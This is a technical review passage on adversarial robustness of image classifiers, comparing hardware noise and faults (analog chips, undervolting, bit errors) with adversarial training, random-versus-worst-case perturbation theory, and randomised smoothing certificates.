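A smaller test appears in an appendix to *NeuralFuse* (2023), a paper on running chips at low voltage, which saves energy but flips bits in the stored weights. It compares an ordinary 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained network of similar design, whose training perturbed the weights as well as the inputs. At an error rate of 1% per bit, about 8% of 8-bit weights contain at least one wrong bit.

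The table shows how many points of accuracy on unaltered images the faults cost.

| Test | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, 32 × 32 crossbar | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Tao and colleagues, 64 × 64 crossbar | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| *NeuralFuse*, 0.5% bit errors | 22.5 | 26.5 |
| *NeuralFuse*, 1% bit errors | 53.7 | 66.7 |

The adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy in all four comparisons. They also started from a lower accuracy, so the final gap is larger than the difference in losses. In the second test, with 1% bit errors, the ordinary network was 38.9% accurate and the adversarially trained one was 23.0% accurate.

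The crossbar results are more convincing than the bit-error results because they compare several networks of each kind, with matching designs. The bit-error test has only one adversarially trained network, its design differs slightly from the others, and the reported spreads are around 10 points. The five ordinary designs in *NeuralFuse* also varied, keeping between 61.0% and 70.1% accuracy at a 0.5% error rate. The adversarially trained network was within that range at 63.2%, but at a 1% error rate it was below all five.

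Stronger adversarial training did not always lead to more damage. On the larger crossbar, the narrow CIFAR-10 network lost 8.57 points after training with a budget of 2/255 and 5.95 with 6/255. The ordinary version lost 3.34. This does not fit well with the steady rise in the train-test gap that Duddu and colleagues found.

Adversarial training made the network more sensitive to the hardware, but a loss of a few points may still be worth accepting. When Tao and colleagues attacked the same narrow design with a budget of 2/255, the ordinary version classified 3.81% of the images correctly on the smaller crossbar, while the version trained with that budget classified 69.04% correctly.

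### Possible causes

Dangarikar and Merkel attribute the conflict to the position of the decision boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the training data, and zeroed weights then distort it and push it back. They call this a hypothesis that their results fit but do not prove. The explanation is also incomplete, because a boundary that starts further away should leave more room for distortion. It needs a reason why the same faults distort an adversarially trained network more.

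One possible reason is that the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the gradient norm, so the distance can grow even as the margin shrinks. Suppose one network has a margin of 0.5 and a gradient norm of 10, while another has a margin of 0.25 and a gradient norm of 1. The boundary is 0.05 away in the first and 0.25 away in the second, so the second is much harder to attack. But a fault that lowers the output by 0.3 changes the class only in the second. Adversarial training could similarly reduce both the margin and the gradient norm, though none of these studies measured whether it does.

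Tao and colleagues looked for the cause inside the networks. The crossbar's errors were larger relative to the signal in the later layers of the adversarially trained networks than in those of the ordinary ones. To find out why, they measured each layer's "cushion", which compares how strongly the layer passes on its actual input with how strongly it passes on random noise:

cushion = ‖Wh‖ / (‖W‖_F ‖h‖)

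Here h is the layer's input and ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A low value means noise grows more than the signal. For the first layer of the example network at x = (1, 1, 0.5), the value is 1.58 / (4.12 × 1.5), or about 0.26.

The cushions were smaller in many of the later layers after adversarial training. A related measure replaces W with the Jacobian from one layer to another. Between the last two convolutional layers of the narrow CIFAR-100 network, it averaged 0.1325 with ordinary training and 0.1304 with adversarial training. The difference, less than 2%, is in the predicted direction but too small to explain much of the extra loss by itself. Tao and colleagues also suggest that adversarial training converges to sharper minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss more.

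*Mind the Scaling Factors* gives a more concrete mechanism for flipped bits. It traces the weakness of adversarially trained networks to the way chips store numbers as integers. The chip multiplies each integer by a scaling factor, which has to be large enough to cover the largest value in the layer. If that value is 3, an 8-bit format needs a factor of 3/127, and flipping the bit worth 64 changes a number by about 1.5. If an outlier raises the largest value to 12, the same flip changes any number in the layer by about 6. Weight decay helps because it reduces the scaling factors. This mechanism cannot explain the results with zeroed weights, since a zero is the same at every scale.

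Another possible explanation is that a network has limited capacity and cannot fully defend both its inputs and its weights. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) explains the reverse trade-off this way, after training an 18-layer network to withstand large weight changes made it easier to attack through its inputs. If capacity is the limit, the conflict should be smaller in wider networks. The crossbar tests are weak evidence that it is. Among the adversarially trained networks, the narrow CIFAR-100 design had the largest loss, 20.12 points, while among the ordinary ones the wide design had the largest, 9.83 points.

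## The view that random hardware noise protects against attacks

An attacker computes the input gradient for one particular set of weights. If the hardware introduces small errors into those weights, it runs a slightly different network, and a change to the image that would badly mislead the original network may do less harm. Some hardware researchers therefore think that faults which slightly reduce a network's accuracy on ordinary images also protect it from altered ones, without any extra effort.

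Three separate effects could produce this protection:

- Noise during training changes the weights the network ends up with, so the finished network may be harder to attack even on perfect hardware.
- A fixed device error makes one chip differ from the attacker's copy of the network in the same way on every run.
- Fresh noise alters the network slightly on every run, so even an attacker who holds the chip never measures exactly the same gradient twice.

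A small hardware error does not always protect the network. If the hardware reads the weight −3 in the example network as −2.9, the gradient at (1, 1, 0.5) changes from (0, −3, 7) to (0, −3, 6.8). The signs stay the same, so the ℓ∞ attack computed for the exact network is still the best one. With a budget of 0.1, it lowers y to −0.58, compared with −0.5 on exact hardware. But an image classifier has thousands of inputs, and small errors in the weights can reverse the signs of the many derivatives that are close to zero.

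### Attacks on an analog chip

The best evidence comes from tests on a physical chip. Corey Lammie and colleagues at IBM describe them in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, a 2024 preprint later published in *Nature Communications* in February 2025.

Analog in-memory computing multiplies numbers inside the memory that holds the weights, which saves the energy a digital chip spends moving the weights. IBM's chip has 64 crossbars of 256 × 256 weights. Its memory devices contain a phase-change material, which conducts electricity well when crystalline and badly when disordered. Mixtures of the two states give intermediate conductances, which represent the sizes of the weights. Two devices hold the positive part of each weight and two hold the negative part.

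Programming noise is the error from writing a weight, and it stays until the chip writes the weight again. Read noise differs each time the chip uses the weight. The circuits that collect the currents also add output noise to each weighted sum.

Lammie and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10, then retrained it with random noise added to its weights so that it would tolerate the chip's noise. They compared five platforms.

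| Platform | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|
| Original network in floating point | 88.42% |
| Retrained network in floating point | 87.80% |
| Retrained network on a simulated digital chip with 4-bit weights | 86.56% |
| Retrained network on a software model of the analog chip | 84.85% |
| Retrained network on the analog chip | 84.31% |

They used three attacks: projected gradient descent, Square Attack and One Pixel. Square Attack and One Pixel use no gradients, and One Pixel changes only a tiny part of the image.

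Their success rate counts only images that the platform classified correctly before the attack, so the platform's own mistakes do not count as successes for the attacker. If a chip gets 84 of 100 images right and an attack makes it misclassify 42 of those, the success rate is 50%. The measure is still slightly biased in favour of a noisy chip, because it excludes the images that noise alone pushes into the wrong class, and these are probably the easiest to attack. About four images in every hundred are excluded for this reason, so the bias should be small.

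All three attacks succeeded least often against the analog chip and slightly more often against its software model. Success rates were higher against the digital chip, higher again against the retrained network in floating point, and highest against the original network. The more robust a platform was, the less accurate it was, and the analog chip was 4.11 points less accurate than the original network.

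The comparison was not quite even, because the attacks on the physical chip were built using its software model, while those on every other platform were built using the platform itself.

Lammie and colleagues also simulated RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, which was too large for the chip. Its task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 86.20% for the original model to 81.96% on the simulated chip, and an attack that replaces words succeeded less often there than on the other platforms. But several of the altered sentences shown in the paper are barely readable, so this attack is not much like an invisible change to an image.

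#### Which noise helped

To find the source of the protection, the IBM group kept one random noise source at a time in the software model and set its strength so that it lowered accuracy by 5 points. Output noise protected the network better than weight noise did. Redrawing the noise at each run, instead of drawing it once, made no difference to the success of the gradient attack.

Lammie and colleagues suggest that output noise protects more than weight noise because its size does not depend on the input. In the example network, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the three weights of a hidden neuron typically shift its sum by 0.1 × ‖x‖₂. This shift is 0.15 at (1, 1, 0.5) and half that for an input half as bright, while output noise is equally large for both. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the two noise sources also differed in position.

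More noise gave more protection but lowered accuracy. Weight noise alone matched the protection of the whole chip only when it was strong enough to lower accuracy by about 5 points. The phase-change devices also drift after the chip writes them. In a simulation, accuracy fell from 87.06% to 80.87% within a week, while robustness tended to rise.

### Fixed errors and an attacker with the same hardware

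A fixed error protects a chip only as long as the attacker doesn't know it. In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. They simulated crossbars whose errors depend on the input and the weights but do not change from run to run. One attacker computed gradients as if the network ran on exact digital hardware. Another ran the network forwards on the same kind of crossbar as the target, recorded the activations and used them to compute the gradients.

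The table gives accuracy under projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, on the 64 × 64 crossbar with the largest errors.

| Test | Digital hardware | Crossbar, attacker ignores it | Crossbar, attacker has the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.78% | 28.47% | 9.73% |
| ImageNet | 0.40% | 10.30% | 0.80% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker with matching hardware removed about three quarters of the crossbar's apparent protection, and on ImageNet nearly all of it. On CIFAR-100, the remaining gain in accuracy under attack was 4 points, but the crossbar's errors lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points, from 71.42% to 55.48%. A better attack might remove more of the protection, since this attacker still computed the backward pass as if the crossbar were exact.

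Attacks designed using the wrong crossbar were less effective than attacks that ignored the hardware. On the crossbar with the smallest errors, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 17.56% under an attack that ignored the hardware and 43.45% under one designed using the crossbar with the largest errors. Differences between chips could therefore make it harder to reuse one attack on many devices.

But this protection did not extend to every attack. Roy and colleagues also trained imitation networks on the target's outputs and attacked those with a budget of 4/255. The digital network's accuracy fell to 18.91% when its own outputs were used for training. Images made using the outputs of the crossbar with the largest errors reduced that crossbar's accuracy to 1.27% and the accuracy of the other two crossbars to below 2%.

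Results from an attacker who ignores the hardware can be misleading, as tests with Square Attack show. With 1,000 trials per image on the digital network and a budget of 4/255, the altered images reduced that network's accuracy to 9.29%, but the crossbar still classified 71.18% of them correctly. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so hidden gradients can't explain the crossbar's higher accuracy. A more likely explanation is that the attack stops as soon as the class changes, which leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where a small hardware error can push it back. The advantage disappeared when the attacker tested changes on one of the crossbars. Accuracy was 66.6% on that crossbar and 67.5% on digital hardware, although this test allowed only 30 trials per image.

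The IBM group gave its attacker access to the physical chip. The chip never stores exactly the intended weights, so the attacker first estimated the actual ones by running 2,000 test multiplications on each crossbar. On a sample of 1,000 images, both the gradient attack and One Pixel worked better when built on the chip than on its software model. Both still succeeded less often than attacks built and tested on the digital chip. This is the strongest result in favour of the view, because some protection remained even though the attacker had access to the chip under attack.

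#### Errors from low voltage

Ordinary digital chips make similar errors when they are undervolted, or run below their normal voltage. Transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, and a calculation that does not finish before the next clock tick can leave wrong bits in the result.

In *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021), Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues proposed undervolting as protection for phones and vehicles. They relied on earlier findings that the errors it causes recur in the same places on one chip but differ between chips. In the simpler version, the undervolted chip classifies the image, and it gave the correct class for 50% to 55% of adversarial images on average. In the other version, the chip classifies each image at normal and at low voltage and raises an alarm if the answers differ. This version detected 77%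 of adversarial images for a CIFAR-10 network and 90% for an ImageNet network, but used about 70% more energy.

On ImageNet, the defence corrected only 10% of the images from the fast gradient sign method, compared with 38% to 66% for attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. That fits the explanation that small errors mainly undo attacks that push an image just past the decision boundary.

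The experiment has two limitations. The processor on the test board kept crashing at low voltage, so Majumdar and colleagues injected the errors artificially. The system detected at least 81% of the images from attackers who knew about the defence, but those attackers worked with random noise or with a different device. In the crossbar simulations, protection against gradient attacks fell most when the attacker's hardware matched the target's.

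### Noise during training

The retrained network in the IBM tests was harder to attack than the original even in floating point, where neither had hardware noise, and its accuracy was only 0.62 points lower. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that similar training significantly improves robustness in networks built on memristors, another kind of analog memory device, even when the devices' imperfections are only partly known in advance. One possible reason is that random noise during training penalises large input gradients, an effect discussed in a later section.

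Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, isolated this effect with a real graphics processor. They trained networks at the lowest stable voltage and tested them at the normal one, so no faults occurred during the tests. They used three network designs, two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), and both ordinary and adversarial training. In each comparison, the network trained at low voltage kept more accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks than the one trained at normal voltage. The gain was smaller for MobileNetV3, the largest of the three designs. Training at low voltage used 34% to 39% less power.

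The cause is less clear. The faults were so small that Omidi and colleagues repeated a multiplication a billion times to measure them, and nearly all fell in the bits that encode fine precision. Running an already trained network at low voltage barely changed its accuracy. Over a whole training run, tiny errors can change how the weights develop, but so can a different random starting point. Repeated runs from several starting points would show whether the faults have a consistent effect beyond this variation. The consistency across designs suggests they might, but Omidi and colleagues call their results preliminary.

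Training with noise must also suit the hardware to keep the network accurate. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, found that a network trained at one noise level lost accuracy when the level differed at test time, as happens when analog chips warm up or age. Varying the noise level during training raised their score for tolerance of changing noise on CIFAR-10 from 72.3% to 97.3% of the best achievable. They did not test attacks, so the effect on adversarial robustness is unknown.

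### Averaging over fresh noise

Fresh noise has the most obvious appeal as a defence, because the attacker cannot copy a network that keeps changing. Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh introduced this idea in *Lower Voltage for Higher Security* (2021) and developed it in *SecureVolt* (2023). In the second paper, they undervolted an Intel processor and found that the same multiplication could be right on one run and wrong on the next. They then simulated such faults in five image classifiers.

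With one fault per 100,000 multiplications, an AlexNet classifier's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 87.5% to 84.8%. Under HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the network's final answers, the network with faults classified 77.7% of the images correctly, compared with 4.8% for the same network without faults. At one fault per 1,000 multiplications, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 19.3%.

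*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) contains the standard objection. Random noise makes the gradient from any single run unreliable, but an attacker can measure it over many runs and follow the average, which is reliable.

Suppose that fresh noise adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 to each derivative measured in the example network. From one measurement, the attacker gets the sign of the −3 wrong 31% of the time and the sign of the 7 wrong 12% of the time. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker needs both signs right to push the network's average output below zero, which happens 61% of the time. The noise slows the attack but does not move the decision boundary, and an attacker who averages 36 measurements reduces the standard deviation to 1 and gets both signs right 99.9% of the time.

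Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Two of the seven used randomness, one by switching off random neurons and the other by randomly resizing and padding each image. Under attack, both fell to 0% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47%.

Roy and colleagues had compared their crossbar with these two random defences. When the attacker ignored the defence, random switching scored 64.26% on CIFAR-10 and random padding scored 44.3% on ImageNet, both well above the crossbar's scores. A high score against an unaware attacker is therefore weak evidence of robustness. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose random defences now have to show that the defences' success does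 not come from hidden gradients.

Averaging does not always remove the whole gain. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, added Gaussian noise to the input during both training and testing. On CIFAR-10, a network without this defence kept 0.2% accuracy under repeated gradient steps, and the network with noise kept 25.5%. When the attack averaged over the noise, the figure fell to 12.0%. They also added noise and an image filter to an adversarially trained network, which raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.28% to 67.24%. The averaging version of AutoAttack brought it down to 62.36%. In both cases averaging removed slightly more than half of the gain. What remained may come partly from training with noise, which averaging cannot undo. (Randomised smoothing, which a later section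 covers, uses random noise in a different way, to prove that no attack within a certain distance can succeed.)

#### What gradient-free attacks can settle

Defenders of noisy hardware reply that it also resists attacks that use no gradients. Lammie and colleagues point out that hiding the gradient has no effect on Square Attack or One Pixel. Both attacks still succeeded less often against the analog chip, so hidden gradients cannot be the whole explanation for its resistance.

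However, noise can hamper these attacks in another way, by making it harder for an attacker who works by trial and error to tell whether a change helped. In the example network, lowering x₃ by 0.01 lowers y by 0.07. If each output carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, y will appear to rise in 31% of comparisons between one run before the change and one run after it. Averaging 36 runs before and 36 runs after reduces this to under 0.2%. Gradient-free attacks must therefore also use averaging before their failure can show that a noisy network is robust.

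The results for low voltage are harder to defend. Islam and colleagues found that their networks were more robust against attackers who knew the weights than against attackers who saw only the answers. They attribute this to faults that disturb the gradient at every step of the attack. Athalye and colleagues list the same pattern as a sign of masked gradients, since extra knowledge should never make an attack weaker. The HopSkipJump results are also inconclusive, because that attack estimates a direction from answers near the decision boundary, where noise changes them most easily. *SecureVolt* reports no attack that averages over the faults.

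The IBM tests do not include such an attack either, even when the attacker had the chip. Averaging cannot remove noise that is drawn only once, so the best IBM evidence against the objection is a simulation in which noise drawn once protected the network as well as noise redrawn at every run. This evidence counters the objection only if the attacker computed the gradient with the same draw used in the test. If the draw changed before the test, the noise acted as an unknown fixed error, and the crossbar simulations suggest that an attacker with matching hardware could remove much of the protection.

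People who choose analog chips to save energy may still get modest protection against attacks without extra measures. Lammie and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as engineers make the chips more precise, and suggest that designers could add noise on purpose and accept a small loss of accuracy.

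## Do random and chosen perturbations measure the same thing?

An attacker picks the change that does the most harm, whereas noise and most hardware faults are random. To first order, the same Jacobian determines the effect of both, but through different norms, and the difference between the norms grows with the number of inputs. A network can therefore withstand random noise dozens of times larger than the chosen change that makes it fail. Researchers disagree about whether one can learn anything about attacks by testing with random noise, but their results are compatible.

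### One Jacobian, two norms

Take a change δ to the d inputs of a network, with ℓ2 length ε. The most it can move the outputs, to first order, is ε times the largest singular value of the Jacobian J. If δ points in a random direction instead, each δᵢ² averages ε²/d, and the products of different entries average zero. The average squared movement of the outputs is then ε²/d times the sum of the squared entries of J. This gives

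worst effect = ε σ_max(J)

typical random effect = ε ‖J‖_F / √d

where σ_max is the largest singular value, ‖J‖_F (the Frobenius norm) is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and "typical" means the root mean square.

With one output, both norms equal ‖g‖₂, the length of the gradient, so the worst effect is √d times the typical one. This factor is 1.7 for the three inputs of the example network, 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. With k outputs, the factor lies between √(d/k) and √d, which is between 18 and 55 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. But a switch between two given classes depends only on the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, so the factor for that switch is again √d.

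In the example network at x = (1, 1, 0.5), a change of ℓ2 length 0.1 moves y by up to 0.76, and a random one typically moves it by 0.44. If each input instead changes by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the change to x₁ has no effect and the other two move y by ±0.3 and ±0.7, so y goes from 0.5 to 1.5, 0.9, 0.1 or −0.5 with equal probability. Only the last value flips the class, so random changes flip it one time in four, while the chosen change of the same size always does.

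Random perturbations become extremely unlikely to change the class as the number of inputs grows. If a linear network has 3,072 derivatives of equal size and an attacker's ℓ∞ budget is twice what is needed to change the class, random changes of the same size typically move the output by only 3.6% of the margin. To change the class, the random sum would have to be 28 standard deviations from its mean, which never happens in practice.

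The size of the gap also depends on the gradient and on the noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, showed that for ℓ∞ changes the gap is a factor of ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, up to a constant, where g is the gradient. This ratio is 1.3 in the example network, and 1 for a network that uses a single input, since only the sign of the change to that input then matters. If the gradient points in a random direction, the ratio is about 0.8√d for d inputs, or 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. Rounding pixel values acts like a small random change to every pixel, so the formula also explains why rounding seldom changes a classifier's answer.

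For Gaussian noise, Franceschi and colleagues found a factor of √d when the noise is equally strong in every direction. The factor shrinks when most of the noise falls in directions the output is sensitive to. Correlated hardware errors, such as the regular patterns that Tung and colleagues found in a simulated GPU, could therefore do more damage than independent errors of the same total size.

### How far random noise has to go

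Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to attack. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, then measured the gap between the two for neural networks. If an image with d inputs is a distance r from the nearest decision boundary, a change in a random direction typically has to be about √d × r long to cross it. They call this a blessing of dimensionality, because a classifier with many inputs can tolerate random noise even when its images lie very close to the boundary.

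Fawzi and colleagues also studied an intermediate case, which they call semi-random noise. The attacker is limited to a random m-dimensional subspace but chooses the worst change within it. Such a subspace typically retains a fraction √(m/d) of the gradient's length, so the attacker needs a change of length √(d/m) × r. An attacker restricted to a hundredth of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. A change of that size can still be invisible on a large photograph. In one demonstration, they built the change entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The network misclassified the altered photograph, which looked the same as the original.

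The formula fitted four image classifiers well. When the perturbation was restricted to a random subspace with a hundredth of the input's dimensions, the measured distance to the boundary was on average between 1.04 and 1.10 times the prediction. This is good evidence for the semi-random case, but the table of results does not cover perturbations along just one random direction, where individual distances vary much more. A random direction can be almost at right angles to the gradient, and then even a very large change may not reach the boundary.

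#### The condition on curvature

The result requires the boundary to be nearly flat. An attack only has to travel a distance r, but random noise travels √d times as far, and a boundary that looks flat close to the image may bend over the longer distance. Fawzi and colleagues measure the bending by the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point without crossing it. If R is the smallest such radius over all points and both sides of the boundary, their condition is

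R ≥ 5c (d/m) r

where c is close to 1 when m is large and much greater than 1 when m = 1. For a subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions, R must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, it must be more than 15,000 times that distance.

The condition applies separately to the boundary between each pair of classes, so the sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it. R is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues looked at two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of real networks instead of measuring it. The slices were nearly flat except at the corners. The close fit of the distances is also indirect evidence of flatness.

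### What errors in noise reveal about attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that mistakes on noisy images and adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel causes errors at a rate μ, and the boundary is flat, then the nearest error is at a distance

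r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of this strength has a typical length of 0.1 × 55, or 5.5, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image.

Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent found for networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most images lay close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained network departed from it most, with its nearest errors further away than its error rate in noise implied. Given how often the networks fail in noise, adversarial examples at these distances need no special explanation.

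A related theorem shows that, for a boundary of any shape, if the classifier's error rate on noisy images is μ, then at least half of those images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, by which, for a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from the other noisy images. The theorem covers attacks on noisy images, but an attacker usually starts with a clean one, and for clean images the prediction again relies on the boundary being nearly flat.

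#### How both results can hold

Fawzi and colleagues use the distance to the boundary to calculate how much noise it takes to cross it, and Ford and colleagues use the same geometry to calculate the distance from the error rate in noise. If the boundary is flat and at distance r, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ produces an error rate of Φ(−r/σ), which gives the following values for a CIFAR-10 image.

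| Typical length of the noise, as a multiple of r | Noisy copies misclassified |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.00003% |
| 18 | 0.13% |
| 28 | 2.3% |
| 55 | 16% |
| 111 | 31% |

Noise 11 times as long as the shortest successful attack is practically harmless, which is the robustness Fawzi and colleagues describe. At 28 times that length, one noisy copy in 44 fails, and even that small error rate shows that the boundary is close.

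The table also shows why an ordinary noise test is a weak measure of adversarial robustness. At σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% corresponds to a boundary 0.23 away, and an error rate of 0.1% to one 0.31 away. A boundary 0.5 away, the ℓ2 budget on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, would require an error rate of about 3 in 10 million. A test with a hundred noisy copies of each image cannot distinguish these error rates. Networks are also far from error rates this low. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified only 77.5% of test images correctly under the same noise.

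#### Where the two come apart

The link implies that training against either attacks or noise should also help against the other. Ford and colleagues found both effects, although noise training gave less protection from attacks than adversarial training did. They also tested CIFAR-10 networks on a standard set of image corruptions. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise (σ up to 0.1) |
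|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | 91.1 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Lower contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |

Both methods helped with noise and this kind of blur but made performance worse in fog and at low contrast. Fog and low contrast alter the whole image in a coordinated way, so the changes are neither small nor random in direction. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for these accidental changes, as well as for attacks.

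MNIST is a clearer exception. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small ℓ∞ changes, but when Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was added to the digits, it classified only 78.2% correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. This is probably because it learned to turn each pixel pure black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. The formula doesn't apply to this network because its decision boundary is not flat.

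A noise test can still expose a false defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that rely on masked gradients, including random resizing and padding, which Athalye and colleagues had broken. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. An engineer can run this test without designing an attack, and a defence that fails it is suspect. Passing does not prove robustness, and a defence that provides real resistance to small changes can also fail, as the MNIST network shows.

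### Measures between the average and the worst case

A designer may want something between the two extremes. The average over random changes can miss a small region of very harmful ones, while the worst case can depend on a change that would almost never occur by chance. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the extremes with one formula,

(average of Lᵠ)^(1/q)

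where L is the loss after a change and the average is over all the changes allowed. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the maximum remains.

When A is the correct class, the random changes of ±0.1 in the example network give four possible losses, 0.20, 0.34, 0.64 and 0.97. The measure is 0.54 at q = 1, 0.85 at q = 10 and 0.96 at q = 100, close to the maximum of 0.97. It approaches the maximum quickly here because the worst change is one of only four possibilities.

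In image classifiers, harmful changes are much rarer. Rice and colleagues measured the following losses on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. The last column gives the loss under projected gradient descent.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| With random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
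| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The ranking of the three networks depends on the measure. The adversarially trained network has the highest loss on average over random changes, but under attack its loss is about a tenth of the others'. Its loss falls below the noise-trained network's somewhere between q = 10 and q = 100. Someone who tested only with random noise would therefore choose the wrong network for a setting where attacks are expected, while testing only with attacks would lead them to accept a higher average loss even where protection from attacks isn't needed.

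Even at q = 1,000, the ordinary network's loss is far below its loss under attack. If a share f of the changes has loss L and the rest have almost none, the measure is about f^(1/q) × L. At q = 1,000, a share of one in a million would bring the measure to 98.6% of L, so the most harmful changes must be far rarer than that, or too rare for the sampling method to find. With 500 samples per image, plain random sampling estimated the ordinary network's loss at q = 1,000 as 1.22 instead of 4.99.

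*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different compromise, which requires a network to withstand most changes rather than all. The example network gives the right answer for 75% of the random changes of ±0.1, so it would meet a requirement of 70% but not one of 80%. Training for this goal takes much less computing than adversarial training and avoids some of its loss of ordinary accuracy. It suits random faults better than attacks, since an attacker will look for the changes on which the network is allowed to fail.

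### Randomised smoothing

One method turns stability under random noise into a proof about the worst case. In randomised smoothing, the system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an existing network, called the base classifier, and returns the most common answer. The result is a new, averaged classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter in ℓ2 norm than

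R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the averaged classifier's answer. Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For noise of σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.99, it is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier. Among all classifiers that give class A to noisy copies with probability p_A, the one that loses most when the image moves by δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, it gives class A with probability

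Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This probability stays above one half, so class A remains the most common answer, as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other base classifier does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the base classifier.

The radius is the same expression that Ford and colleagues use for the distance to the nearest error. They use it as an estimate for the original network, which holds if the boundary is flat, while Cohen and colleagues prove it as a guarantee for the averaged classifier, whatever the network. In the example network with noise of σ = 0.05, 90.5% of noisy copies stay in class A, so the guaranteed radius is 0.05 × 1.31, or 0.066. This equals the true ℓ2 distance to the boundary because the boundary is flat near this input.

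The guarantee covers the averaged classifier, not the original network. Even if the original network puts 99% of the noisy copies in class A, some of the 1% it misclassifies could lie right next to the image, and an attacker who can query the network directly may find them. The averaged classifier is safe because a few nearby errors do not change the majority vote. The guarantee also does not apply to a noisy analog chip, because it requires Gaussian noise of known strength on the input and a vote over many runs.

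#### The size and cost of the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, where no other method had produced certified results. A test image counts as certified at a given radius if the averaged classifier classifies it correctly and the theorem guarantees that no attack within that radius can succeed.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
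| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

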